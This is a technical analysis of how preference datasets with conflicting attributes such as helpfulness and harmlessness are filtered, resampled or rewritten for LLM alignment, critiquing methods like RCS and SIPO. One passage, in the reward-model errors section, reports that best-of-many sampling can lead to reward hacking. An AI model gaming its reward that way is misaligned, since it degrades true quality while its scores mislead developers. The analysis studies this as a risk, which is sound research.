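Those percentages also do not apply to the HelpSteer data on which Li and colleagues trained. According to their appendix, they first removed every response that, combined with its prompt, exceeded 512 tokens, the limit of one of their models. Removing these responses and the tied pairs reduced a dataset of 37,120 responses to 970 training pairs and 216 validation pairs. The length limit also removes many of the most detailed answers, even though verbosity is one of the two attributes under study.

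Far more than 18% of the remaining pairs may conflict. Li and colleagues used 582 conflicting HelpSteer pairs in a later stage of their method. If these all came from the 970 training pairs, at least 60% of the training pairs conflicted.

The 60% discard rate for HelpSteer2 depends on a reward model, because the dataset has no harmlessness ratings. In their experiment on selecting pairs, Xu and colleagues scored harmlessness with the implicit reward of a model trained by DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a set of safety questions. Most HelpSteer2 prompts are ordinary requests, for which neither response is likely to be dangerous. If the harmlessness scores on such prompts were pure noise, the filter would still discard 50% of the pairs, so the 60% rate is weak evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in this dataset. Xu and colleagues also suggest that implicit reward models generalise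 less well than explicit ones.

For the UltraFeedback figure, Zhang and colleagues count a conflict when one response is better on an attribute but the overall preference favors the other. This includes pairs on which all the attributes agree but contradict the overall label. It also includes every pair on which two attributes disagree, because the overall label must contradict one of them. If the figure is a share of response pairs, fewer than 30% of them can have attributes that conflict with each other. Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflicts they count mainly to poor data quality rather than real trade-offs.

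*MAPES* (2026) applies a much looser test to about 36,000 UltraFeedback pairs. It discards a pair only if the chosen response leads on none of the four attributes. It assigns each remaining pair to the attribute on which the chosen response leads most, even if the rejected response scores higher on others. So two projects can filter the same dataset for "conflict" and keep very different pairs.

### How the loss grows with the number of attributes

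Take $K$ unrelated attributes and no ties. The first attribute prefers one response, and each of the other $K-1$ agrees with it half the time. The probability that all of them agree is therefore

$$P(\text{consistent}) = 2^{1-K}.$$

| Attributes | Pairs that are consistent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 0.006% |

These figures hold if the label comes from one of the attributes or the filter swaps labels when necessary. Without swapping, a separate overall label unrelated to the attributes would halve them.

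Engineers who optimise designs for many goals know this problem well. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) notes that as the number of goals grows, a larger share of the alternatives can be undominated, so dominance becomes less useful for separating good from bad. When 16 responses are scored on two unrelated attributes, an average of 3.4 are undominated. With 15 unrelated attributes, all 16 are nearly always undominated.

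Real attributes are related. If the leads on two attributes are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the attributes agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Two attributes with a correlation of 0.5 agree on two thirds of pairs, and two with a correlation of −0.5 agree on one third. In BeaverTails, helpfulness and harmlessness agree on 46.17% of pairs, which implies a correlation of about −0.12. Taken at face value, this estimate means the two are only weakly opposed in this dataset.

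But random labelling errors push any conflict rate towards 50%, and the BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed with one another only a little over 60% of the time. If one worker supplied each label and errors were random and independent, workers would be right about 74% of the time. An observed conflict rate of 54% would then correspond to a true rate of about 67% and a correlation of −0.5. These assumptions are crude, because the dataset's rule that harmless answers outrank harmful ones makes some errors less random than others. Still, a conflict rate near 50% can come from unrelated attributes or from noisy labels on opposed attributes. In the second case, a filter deletes many pairs that don't really conflict and keeps many that do.

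The formula can also be checked against HelpSteer, because Wang and colleagues report each attribute's correlation with helpfulness across all responses, and Tsoi and Dönmez measured how often each attribute conflicts with helpfulness.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Conflicts predicted | Conflicts measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 18% | 3% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 28% | 7% |
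| Complexity | 0.24 | 42% | 20% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 42% | 23% |

The predictions are in nearly the right order but are far too high. Ties probably explain much of the gap. Two attributes are most likely to favor different responses when one response's lead is small, and whole-number ratings turn small leads into ties, which are left out of the count. The correlations are also between ratings across all responses in the dataset, not between the rating differences for two responses to the same prompt. For whole-number ratings with ties removed, the formula tends to overestimate how much a filter discards.

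### Fifteen attributes

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered the scaling problem in *STAGE* when they set out to compare their own method with RCS, the sampling method of Xu and colleagues. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning that introduces attributes one at a time. The STAGE and RCS papers share two authors. The comparison used 15 attributes, including accuracy, candor, creativity and numerical sensitivity. Qwen3-235B, a large language model, scored every response from 1 to 5 on each attribute.

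The paper sampled 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, which gives 120 pairs per prompt and 2.4 million pairs in all. The dominance filter and some unspecified "sampling constraints" left fewer than 2,000 pairs, less than 0.1% of the total. If each prompt supplied at most one pair, as in RCS, more than 90% of the prompts yielded no pair.

With 15 unrelated attributes and no ties, only about 146 of the 2.4 million comparisons should be consistent. The actual number could be almost 14 times as high. An obvious explanation is that the attributes are positively correlated, since an accurate answer also tends to be helpful and well reasoned. A correlation of just 0.06 between every two attributes would be enough to close the gap, with about 2,000 comparisons passing the filter. At 0.5, one comparison in eight would pass, or 300,000.

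Ties can account for the gap even if the attributes are uncorrelated. The next table shows how many comparisons would pass the filter with 15 uncorrelated attributes, depending on how often two responses tie on an attribute.

| Share of ties on each attribute | Strict dominance | Ordinary dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 146 | 146 |
| 10% | 30 | 612 |
| 20% | 5 | 2,257 |
| 30% | 1 | 7,498 |
| 50% | 0 | 63,998 |

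Tong and colleagues describe their rule as requiring a score "higher or equal" on every attribute, which is ordinary dominance. If five scores were equally common, ties would occur 20% of the time, and that alone would lead us to expect more than 2,000 pairs to survive. A single judge's scores probably cluster around a few values and correlate across attributes, and both tendencies should let many more pairs through. If the rule was ordinary dominance, then, surprisingly few pairs were left. The sampling constraints may have removed most of the pairs that passed, or the filter may have been stricter than described. Without knowing the tie rate and the constraints, we can't infer from the result how closely the 15 attributes are related.

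It does show that a filter can run out of data even with 120 pairs per prompt to choose from, partly because many of the attributes are irrelevant to a given prompt. A maths question, to use Tong and colleagues' example, doesn't test ethical compliance. They had the judge mark which attributes each prompt could test and used these marks to balance their choice of prompts, but a filter could also use them to ignore irrelevant attributes. If only five attributes counted for each prompt, and the scores on them were unrelated and never tied, 7.5 of the 120 pairs would be consistent on average.

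Tong and colleagues instead dropped the dominance requirement for this comparison. For each of the 20,000 prompts, they used a response from Qwen3-235B as the chosen response and one from Qwen3-0.6B, the small model they were training, as the rejected response. They report that these pairs had usable margins across the 15 attributes, but don't describe testing each pair for dominance. A much larger model will usually write the better answer, but that answer could easily score lower on one of the 15 attributes. Qwen3-235B also scored the training data. The benchmark scores the paper lists under "RCS-adapted" therefore measure imitation of a stronger model and provide little evidence about dominance filtering.

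### Which prompts and responses disappear

When a dataset has only two responses per prompt, deleting a pair also deletes its prompt, so a 60% failure rate leaves about 4,300 of HelpSteer2's 10,681 prompts. Datasets with more responses per prompt lose fewer prompts, which is the reason to sample extra responses.

None of these studies breaks down the lost prompts by topic, but there is some evidence about which *responses* go missing. Xu and colleagues give an example with three answers to a question about whether siblings should be allowed to marry. The scores are for helpfulness and harmlessness:

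- a detailed answer that explains the genetic risks and the law (0.6, 0.9)
- a vaguer answer about historical customs (0.5, 0.8)
- a one-line answer that it is not advisable (0.4, 1.0)

The first answer dominates the second, so the filter keeps that pair. The third answer is the safest but least helpful, so it conflicts with both others and never enters the training data. In general, the filter removes any response that is the best of its group on one attribute and the worst on another, because it conflicts with every other response. The filter keeps responses that are consistently good or consistently bad across attributes. On dangerous questions, it is likely to remove blunt refusals.

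A filter that judges responses one at a time can also discard good answers. The earlier filter that Xu, Chen and colleagues examined removes any response that is above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. With two rewards it removed 35,937 responses, about 9% of those generated during training, and with three it removed 58,689, or about 14%. Of the removed responses, 23% with two rewards and 27% with three matched the correct tool call exactly. Most were also still usable in pairs, since 88% and 87% either dominated or were dominated by at least one of the three other responses to the same prompt. The filter's decisions also depended on which other responses were in the group. When the researchers enlarged the group from four responses to 64, the decision changed for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three. A pairwise dominance test avoids this problem because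 its result depends only on the two responses compared.

Xu and colleagues checked whether their filter makes the text more repetitive using self-BLEU, which measures how much the responses in a dataset overlap in wording. The original dataset scored 0.932. Pairs chosen from newly sampled responses scored 0.949 with the dominance condition and 0.955 when chosen only by the largest gap in average reward. The extra repetition seems to come from using sampled responses, not from the filter. But self-BLEU compares only wording, so it would not show whether the filter had removed most of the prompts on one subject.

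## Can sampling more responses replace the discarded pairs?

With two or three attributes, eight extra responses per prompt are enough to find a consistent pair for nearly every prompt. Training on the new pairs recovers most of the helpfulness lost by filtering alone. The dominance condition still reduces helpfulness somewhat, even when the number of pairs stays the same.

### Filtering without new samples

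Xu and colleagues first tried filtering alone. They trained a LLaMA-3 model with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K to make it harmless, and then trained copies of it for helpfulness on UltraFeedback. One copy used all the pairs, one used only the consistent pairs, and one used only the inconsistent pairs. (An appendix names HelpSteer2 as the helpfulness dataset, but the scores for all the pairs match the paper's UltraFeedback results exactly.)

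The harmless rate is the share of answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that Llama-Guard-3-8B classified as harmless. The helpfulness win rate is the share of general instructions from AlpacaEval on which GPT-4o chose the model's answer over that of the starting model, which had no preference training. Since the two measures use different prompts, a model could score highly on both by refusing the harmful requests and answering the general instructions well.

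| Preference training | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| Harmlessness only | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Harmlessness, then all UltraFeedback pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Harmlessness, then consistent pairs | 90.96 | 43.35 |
| Harmlessness, then inconsistent pairs | 43.12 | 74.12 |

The consistent pairs preserved harmlessness, but they raised helpfulness by only 7 points, compared with 36 for the full dataset. The resulting model was still less helpful than the starting model.

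Xu and colleagues have given two explanations for this. In an earlier version of the paper, *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), they suggested that filtering removes useful information about helpfulness. In the 2026 version, they suggest that the dataset became too small. Size alone is a poor explanation, because the inconsistent subset was also smaller than the full dataset and produced the most helpful model. Size could explain the result only if the consistent subset was much smaller than the inconsistent one. The paper doesn't give the sizes, but for HelpSteer2 the share of pairs that fail the test is 40% in the 2025 version and 60% in the 2026 version. If UltraFeedback splits in a similar way, each subset had roughly half the pairs.

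The way harmlessness was scored suggests another explanation. The scores are the harmless model's implicit rewards, so a pair is inconsistent when harmlessness training had moved the model towards the rejected response. Training on such pairs partly undoes the harmlessness training, which had lowered helpfulness by 14 points. This is consistent with the last row of the table, where the harmless rate was lower than the starting model's.

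Other research also suggests that filtering can hurt performance even when it doesn't shrink the dataset. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on each of three datasets with a fixed budget of 1,800 labels. Their method selects the labels predicted to change the model most. When they excluded conflicting pairs and used the same number of labels on other pairs, the average reward fell in all nine settings. But the method tends to rank conflicting pairs highly, so excluding them meant using lower-ranked labels instead.

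In image generation, by contrast, *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) reports that ordinary DPO scored 11.5% lower when trained only on conflicting pairs than when trained on randomly sampled ones. Conflicting pairs can evidently be less useful than average for ordinary DPO but still useful when a method selects them well.

### How RCS builds a pair

To keep the prompts that filtering would lose, Xu and colleagues developed Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS). It makes a new pair for each prompt in five steps:

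1. Sample $n$ responses to the prompt from the starting model. The main experiments use $n = 8$ and a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unsharpened and so gives varied responses.
2. Add the original chosen and rejected responses. With $n = 8$ this makes ten responses and 45 possible pairs.
3. Score every response on every attribute with reward models.
4. Compare all the responses with one another and keep the pairs in which one strictly dominates the other.
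5. From these, select the pair with the largest gap on the attribute that the model is about to learn.

Step 5 is for sequential training, in which the model learns one attribute after another. RCS leaves the first dataset unchanged because it has no earlier attribute to conflict with. It rebuilds each later dataset so that the pairs agree with the attributes already learned. When the model learns all attributes at once, the last step instead selects the pair with the largest gap in the weighted sum of the rewards.

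In the earlier example, a and b are a conflicting pair, with a as the chosen response. RCS samples four more responses, e to h, and scores all six.

| Response | Source | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | original, chosen | 8 | 3 |
| b | original, rejected | 4 | 9 |
| e | sampled | 7 | 8 |
| f | sampled | 5 | 5 |
| g | sampled | 9 | 4 |
| h | sampled | 2 | 6 |

Of the 15 possible pairs, 11 conflict and four pass.

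| Pair that passes | Lead in helpfulness | Lead in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| g over a | +1 | +1 |
| b over h | +2 | +3 |
| e over f | +2 | +3 |
| e over h | +5 | +2 |

If the model is learning helpfulness, RCS selects e over h. Without the dominance condition, it would select g over h, where g leads by 7 in helpfulness but trails by 2 in harmlessness. The condition therefore reduces the helpfulness gap by two points in this case.

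The new pair contains neither original response, and e doesn't beat both of them, since a is more helpful and b is more harmless. RCS needs only a response that is better than some other response in the pool, which is much easier to find than one that beats both originals. The new pair keeps the prompt in the dataset but doesn't show how much risk to accept for a more detailed answer, which was the tradeoff in the original pair.

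### How many samples are enough?

A prompt fails if no response in the pool strictly dominates another. For two attributes, put the $m$ responses in order of helpfulness, from lowest to highest. The prompt fails only if harmlessness falls at every step. If the attributes are unrelated and there are no ties, every order of harmlessness is equally likely, and only one of the $m!$ orders has this property. The chance of failure is therefore

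$$P(\text{no usable pair}) = \frac{1}{m!}, \qquad m = n + 2.$$

With three unrelated attributes there is no such simple formula, but we can count the orderings in which no response dominates another. The table shows how many of 10,000 prompts would fail.

| Sampled responses, $n$ | Pool size, $m$ | Failures, two attributes | Failures, three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 417 | 2,622 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 612 |
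| 8 | 10 | 0.003 | 15 |

Xu and colleagues (2025) measured failures on UltraFeedback for values of $n$ from 2 to 16. The share of prompts that failed fell as $n$ rose for two, three and four attributes. They chose conciseness as the fourth because it is hard to reconcile with the others. At $n = 8$, no prompts failed with two attributes and 30 failed with three. If they used 10,000 prompts, as in training, 30 failures is twice what unrelated attributes would give, so the three attributes may be slightly opposed.

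Every prompt had a consistent pair with two attributes, but this is little evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are compatible, because ten responses would almost always include a consistent pair even if the attributes were unrelated. On average, half of the 45 pairs would be consistent. Sampling becomes inadequate only when there are many attributes, as in the 15-attribute experiment by Tong and colleagues, where most prompts had no consistent pair among 16 responses. When there are too few consistent pairs, Xu and colleagues suggest leaving an attribute out of the rule or allowing a few inconsistent pairs.

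### Results of training in sequence

The main experiment starts from the same harmless model as the filtering test and compares four kinds of data for the helpfulness stage. "Mixed" data adds the harmlessness pairs to the original helpfulness pairs, so that the model continues to train on harmlessness. "Average gap" data comes from sampled responses, like RCS data, but each pair consists of the responses with the highest and lowest average rewards, whether or not the first dominates the second.

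| Data for the helpfulness stage | UltraFeedback: harmless | UltraFeedback: helpful | HelpSteer2: harmless | HelpSteer2: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 | 71.24 | 60.24 |
| Mixed | 76.53 | 63.72 | 83.26 | 52.09 |
| Average gap | 74.57 | 66.88 | 80.76 | 55.40 |
| RCS | 84.42 | 71.13 | 84.15 | 62.85 |

RCS gave the highest harmless rate on both datasets. Its helpfulness was the highest on HelpSteer2 and about one point below that of the original pairs on UltraFeedback. Compared with the consistent subset of UltraFeedback, RCS gained 28 points of helpfulness and lost 6.5 points of harmlessness.

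Harmlessness still fell by about 6 points from the harmless model's 90.38%, even though the chosen response in every RCS pair scored higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. Consistent pairs therefore do not ensure improvement on every attribute.

Different learning rates confound the comparison with the original pairs. Xu and colleagues used $10^{-4}$ for the original pairs, but $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for RCS pairs on UltraFeedback and $10^{-5}$ on HelpSteer2. Smaller steps tend to keep a model closer to its starting point, which here was 90% harmless. Some of the harmlessness advantage of 28 points on UltraFeedback and 13 on HelpSteer2 may therefore come from the learning rate. The lower rate is less likely to explain the helpfulness scores, since smaller steps should, if anything, have slowed the model's progress on this new attribute.

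The researchers also repeated the experiment with SPO, a variant of MODPO for sequential training that uses the previous stage's model as its reference. On UltraFeedback, switching from DPO to SPO with the original pairs raised the harmless rate from 57% to 63% and lowered helpfulness from 72% to 66%. SPO with RCS data reached a harmless rate of 88% and helpfulness of 69%. Changing the data, and the learning rate along with it, therefore made much more difference than changing the algorithm.

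Two further checks gave similar results. When the model learned helpfulness first and harmlessness second, it reached 85% harmless and 72% helpful with RCS, compared with 75% and 62% with the original pairs. Mistral-7B, trained on the UltraFeedback pairs built with LLaMA-3, reached 70% harmless and 80% helpful, compared with 51% and 74% with the original pairs. However, its harmless rate had been 86% before the helpfulness stage.

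#### Adding truthfulness

With three attributes, the model learned truthfulness last, and Xu and colleagues measured it with the multiple-choice benchmark TruthfulQA. They ran two versions of the experiment. In one, RCS built the data for both the helpfulness and the truthfulness stages. In the other, all models went through the first two stages on the original data, and only the data for the last stage differed. These are the UltraFeedback results:

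| Data | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs throughout | 52.69 | 70.93 | 67.03 |
| RCS in the last stage only | 62.11 | 76.14 | 68.07 |
| RCS in both later stages | 86.34 | 75.52 | 67.04 |

Using RCS from the second stage on kept the harmless rate above 85%. Using it only at the end restored little of the harmlessness the model had lost, so most of the benefit seems to come from preventing the loss. Truthfulness, which the last stage was meant to teach, hardly differed between the three models.

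### What the dominance condition contributes

RCS changes where the responses come from, how large the gaps are, and whether the attributes agree. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues trained two variants on HelpSteer2. One selects the pair with the largest helpfulness gap without requiring dominance. The other requires dominance but selects a consistent pair at random.

| Data | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
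|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 71.24 | 60.24 | 65.74 |
| Largest gap, no dominance condition | 70.00 | 69.56 | 69.78 |
| Dominance condition, random pair | 86.73 | 55.04 | 70.88 |
| Dominance condition, largest gap (RCS) | 84.15 | 62.85 | 73.50 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the dominance condition. With two attributes and ten responses, nearly every prompt yields a consistent pair, so the two datasets should also be about the same size. Comparing these rows is therefore a cleaner test of the condition than the original filtering experiment. The condition raised the harmless rate by 14 points but lowered helpfulness by 7.

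The condition traded some helpfulness for harmlessness, at a favorable rate if the two measures count equally. RCS has a better weighted average than the variant without the condition when harmlessness counts for more than about 32% of the total. Xu and colleagues correctly point out that only RCS beats the original pairs on both attributes, but its gain in helpfulness comes from the new responses and the large gaps, and the condition reduces that gain.

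Selecting the pair with the largest gap had the opposite effect. Compared with selecting a random consistent pair, it raised helpfulness by 8 points and lowered the harmless rate by less than 3 points.

A better argument for the condition comes from the "average gap" data, which accounts for harmlessness by averaging the rewards. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on this data was 81% harmless and 55% helpful, and RCS did better on both measures. One possible reason is that an average depends on the scale of each reward, and there is no particular reason for implicit rewards from two separately trained models to have the same scale. If harmlessness scores vary twice as widely as helpfulness scores, they have more influence on the choice of pair even at equal weights. A dominance test is unaffected by scale because it uses only the order of the scores on each attribute.

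The variant with random pairs also suggests roughly how much dataset size mattered in the filtering test. Training on the original HelpSteer2 pairs raised helpfulness by 24 points over the harmless model, and training on random consistent pairs raised it by 19, or 79% of that gain. On UltraFeedback, the filtered subset achieved only 20% of the gain from the full dataset. Consistent pairs can evidently teach helpfulness well when there are enough of them, which suggests that size was a substantial part of the problem. But the datasets differ, and only one set of responses was newly sampled, so these percentages can't show exactly how much of the loss was due to size.

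### Errors in the reward models

RCS depends on reward scores, so Xu and colleagues tried four sets of reward models on HelpSteer2. Two sets used implicit reward models, trained with DPO on either HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback, and two used ArmoRM, an explicit reward model that scores several attributes. Harmless rates ranged from 83% to 87% and helpfulness from 62% to 63%. All four sets gave better results than the original pairs on both measures.

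They attribute this robustness to the dominance test, which depends only on which response scores higher. That argument holds when the score gap is large, but in sequential training RCS maximises the gap on only one attribute, and the gap in harmlessness can be tiny.

Picking the extremes of a pool creates another risk, because an unusually high score is more likely than an ordinary one to be an overestimate. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studied the related practice of sampling up to 1,024 responses and returning the one with the highest reward. With large samples, this consistently led to reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. RCS picks from only ten responses, and GPT-4o and Llama-Guard did the final scoring rather than its own reward models, so the results so far don't suggest a serious problem. But more attributes call for larger pools, which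 make this kind of error more likely.

### Cost

Xu and colleagues spent 15 minutes sampling responses to 10,000 prompts and 40 minutes training on eight H800 graphics processors, for a total of 1.38 times the training time alone. Mixed data doubled the training time. Developers can reuse the pairs for other models, as with Mistral-7B.

The figure of 1.38 excludes the time needed to obtain reward models. In sequential training, the harmlessness model is already available from the first stage, but an implicit reward model for helpfulness requires a separate DPO run. If that run also took 40 minutes, the total time would be about 2.4 times that of basic training. A ready-made explicit reward model would make the extra run unnecessary.

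### When both responses are poor

One response can dominate another even when both are bad. If a weak model's two responses to a hard prompt score (2, 3) and (1, 1) out of 10, the first strictly dominates the second and RCS can use the pair. The model then learns to favor a bad answer over a worse one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that it affects any method that selects sampled pairs by reward gap.

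To reduce it, they tried the two thresholds described earlier on LLaMA-3.2-3B, a smaller model that is more likely to write poor responses. The model learned both attributes at once.

| Rule | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| RCS | 80.76 | 61.98 |
| RCS, reward gap above 0.2 | 82.11 | 62.36 |
| RCS, chosen response's reward above 0.5 | 79.03 | 62.61 |

The minimum gap helped slightly on both measures, but two poor responses can still be far enough apart to pass it. The minimum reward addresses this problem, but it raised helpfulness by less than a point and lowered the harmless rate by almost two. Each rule was run only once, so differences this small may be noise. A minimum reward also needs an explicit reward model, because implicit rewards for different prompts aren't on a common scale.

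Better responses made a much larger difference than either threshold. The small model reached 90.38% harmless and 65.09% helpful when the researchers trained it on pairs built from the larger LLaMA-3 model's responses.

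## Can a model write a response that beats both sides of a conflicting pair?

RCS finds a different pair for the same prompt without resolving the original conflict. A more ambitious method keeps both original responses and has a model write a third that is better than each of them on every attribute. The third response then forms a consistent pair with each original. Models can do this fairly well when the attributes are correctness and detail. In the best-documented attempt with helpfulness and harmlessness, the new responses were, on average, less helpful than the more helpful original.

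### How high the bar is

The new response must score higher than both originals on each attribute. For a = (8, 3) and b = (4, 9), it must score above 8 on helpfulness and above 9 on harmlessness. Response c = (9, 10) meets both requirements. Response e = (7, 8) meets neither, although anyone who gives helpfulness a weight between 0.25 and 0.83 would prefer it to both a and b.

If the new response comes from the same source as the originals and the attributes are unrelated, each of the three responses is equally likely to be the best on a given attribute. The new one therefore beats both originals on two attributes with probability 1/9, and on three with probability 1/27. With eight new responses and two attributes, at least one succeeds for 46% of conflicting pairs. RCS would find a usable pair among the same eight responses for almost every prompt.

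For some pairs, no response can beat both originals. If either original is on the prompt's Pareto front, nothing can dominate it. Even if neither is on the front, there may be no single response that dominates both. For example, if the only better responses are (9, 4) and (5, 10), the first dominates a and the second dominates b, but neither dominates both. Rating scales also impose a limit, because nothing can beat a response that has the top score. And some attributes conflict by definition, as when a response would have to be both longer than the longer original and shorter than the shorter one.

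Huang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) that the prompt itself often sets the limit. They drew 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt and had a language model grade their helpfulness from 1 to 5. On pure safety prompts, over 30% of responses scored 1, and drawing more did not improve the distribution of scores. Models trained in sequence on pairs selected from these samples were at least 97.5% harmless but won only 34% to 46% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 50% for the starting model.

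This evidence is weaker than it looks, because drawing more responses from the same model shouldn't change the share that get each score, even if a few excellent ones turn up. A better measure would be the score of the best safe response to each prompt. A better writer could also produce responses that this model doesn't sample.

Their remedy, MORA, rewrites the prompt and has the model write the responses. A language model merges a prompt that gets unhelpful answers with one that calls for a different quality, producing several variants. MORA keeps the variants that draw both acceptable and unacceptable answers from the model on the other attributes, then pairs the best acceptable answer with the worst unacceptable one. With two attributes, this usually gives a consistent pair, but the pair is for a new prompt, so the original conflict remains.

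### An early approach: a separate editor

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate model to edit other models' responses. This model takes a question, a response and a list of attributes to improve, and writes a revised response.

The editor was trained on ordinary preference data, with conflicting pairs used in both directions. Suppose response a is more helpful and response b is more harmless. In one training example, the input is b with an instruction to improve helpfulness, and the target is a. In the other, the input is a with an instruction to improve harmlessness, and the target is b. The two examples don't contradict each other, because each instruction asks for improvement only on the attributes where the target is better. For attributes on which the responses tie, the instruction is to write an equally good answer.

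In use, though, the editor has to improve every attribute at once. A conflicting pair shows only how to gain on one attribute by giving up another, so the only examples of improving every attribute are pairs in which one response strictly dominates the other.

Yang and colleagues tested editors with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the outputs of ten models, using ten attributes from three datasets. GPT-4 compared each response with the dataset's reference answer, before and after editing. Of the 300 resulting win rates, only one fell: Claude 3 Sonnet's win rate on harmlessness dropped 3.8 points with the smallest editor. But win rates are averages over many responses, so they can rise on all attributes even if most individual edits improve one attribute and damage another. Each edit also had only one response to beat, rather than the two in a conflicting pair.

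In the same experiments, LLaMA2-Chat-70B revised its own answers without any extra training. Compared with the unedited answers, the revisions raised its win rate by about 2 points on harmlessness, 8 on helpfulness and 10 on humor. On the four UltraFeedback attributes, the gains were between 14 and 26 points.

### How SIPO works

SIPO, the method of Li and colleagues, builds self-revision into training. Their main experiments use LLaMA-2-7B, first fine-tuned on the responses in the dataset. The process has seven steps:

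1. Train one DPO model per attribute on that attribute's labels.
2. Take the prompts of conflicting pairs and generate new responses with MOD under several weight vectors.
3. Have a model review each response and suggest three improvements.
4. Have the models rewrite the response in light of the review, using the same weights as before.
5. Score the results with the models' implicit rewards, and keep a response only if it scores above both originals on every reward. If several pass, keep the one with the highest average.
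6. Pair the surviving response with each original, always as the chosen response.
7. Continue training each attribute's model on these pairs with DPO, plus a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response.

A successful run on a and b would produce c and add the pairs c over a and c over b. Both attribute models train on both pairs with the same labels, so the final step provides no information about how the attributes differ.

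*SIPO* repairs models that have already trained on conflicting pairs, because its first step uses all the pairs. The instructions published with the code confirm this for HelpSteer. As with DPO soups, conflicting pairs can make the helpfulness model more harmful, and that model then helps to write and score the new responses.

Li and colleagues intended to use a mixture of the attribute models as the reviewer, but they found that the models wrote similar reviews, so they used only the harmlessness model on BeaverTails and only the correctness model on HelpSteer. According to the code's instructions, a rewritten response is kept only if it is no worse than the version before rewriting.

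The filter uses six rewards for two attributes. Two come from the attribute models, and the other four come from models made by averaging those two models' parameters at intermediate weights. The extra four should add little, since a response that scores higher on both attributes should also score higher on any weighted sum of them. In an appendix experiment that supports this, filtering with the two attribute models alone gave average scores of 3.38 for helpfulness and 0.86 for harmlessness, compared with 3.36 and 0.37 for all six.

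The added term in step 7 is meant to stop the model from forgetting, and in principle it also counteracts likelihood displacement. It is weak at first because Li and colleagues give it a weight of 0.1 and divide it by the length of the response. For a response of 100 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, the initial gradient raising the chosen response's log-probability is 0.05 from the DPO loss and 0.001 from the added term. The two become equal only when the margin reaches about 4.6. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) criticises this combination on theoretical and experimental grounds and proposes a bounded loss that guarantees a minimum probability for the chosen response.

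SIPO with MOD took 81 GPU-hours on BeaverTails, compared with 30 for MODPO at six weight vectors. Generating and rewriting responses with MOD took 64 of the 81 hours. When Li and colleagues replaced MOD with averaged models, the total fell to 29 hours.

### The reward estimate behind the filter

The formula that Li and colleagues print for the filter's reward on attribute $i$ is

$$\hat r_i(x,y) = \beta\log\pi_i(y|x) + \beta\log Z(x),$$

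where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The reference model is missing. DPO's implicit reward subtracts $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, and that term doesn't cancel when the filter compares two responses, because it depends on the response. If $d_i$ is the new response's lead over an original $y$ in proper implicit reward, the printed formula gives a lead of

$$d_i + \beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

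The bracketed term is the same for every attribute, so a new response gains on all attributes at once if the reference model assigns it a higher probability than the originals, whatever its quality. Short and generic text benefits most. If the reference model's log-probability averages −0.5 per token, a response 50 tokens shorter than the original gains 2.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which is enough for a curt refusal to "dominate" a detailed answer.

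The formula may well be a misprint, since the paper's DPO losses also lack their logarithms and its added likelihood term has the wrong sign. The new HelpSteer responses were also more detailed than the originals, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that strongly favors short text. The published instructions don't show whether it is a misprint, because they pass the starting model to the filter script, which needs that model anyway to load the attribute models.

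Even the correct implicit reward favors the new responses. When the DPO-trained model generates a response, the log-ratio to the reference model is positive on average, because that average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, which is positive whenever they differ. The original responses have no such guarantee, and likelihood displacement can make their implicit rewards negative. A new response can then outscore both originals just because it is the sort of text the trained model produces. SIPO generates from a mixture of models, so this argument holds only approximately, but it is a reason to check the filter's results against other scores.

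### Do the new responses dominate?

Li and colleagues' filter found a winning response for 2,102 of 2,500 conflicting pairs from BeaverTails (84%) and 369 of 582 from HelpSteer (63%). If attributes were unrelated and responses were of ordinary quality, as assumed earlier, four candidates per prompt would yield a winner 31% of the time, and eight would yield one 46% of the time. SIPO's candidates were therefore much better than ordinary ones, or its filter was lenient.

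Li and colleagues then scored the responses with public reward models that were not used in the filtering. For each attribute, they compared the average score of the new responses with that of whichever group of originals scored higher.

| Dataset | Attribute | New responses against the better originals |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness | −11.75% |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness | +96.83% |
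| HelpSteer | Correctness | +6.03% |
| HelpSteer | Verbosity | +27.44% |

On HelpSteer, the new responses were better on both attributes. These attributes are compatible, since a writer can add true and relevant details to an answer. In Li and colleagues' example, the rewritten response is much longer and still accurate.

On BeaverTails, the new responses were on average 0.4 points less helpful than the originals they were supposed to beat, even though the filter had passed every one of them as more helpful. If the individual differences were roughly symmetric around that average, more than half of the new responses were less helpful than their originals.

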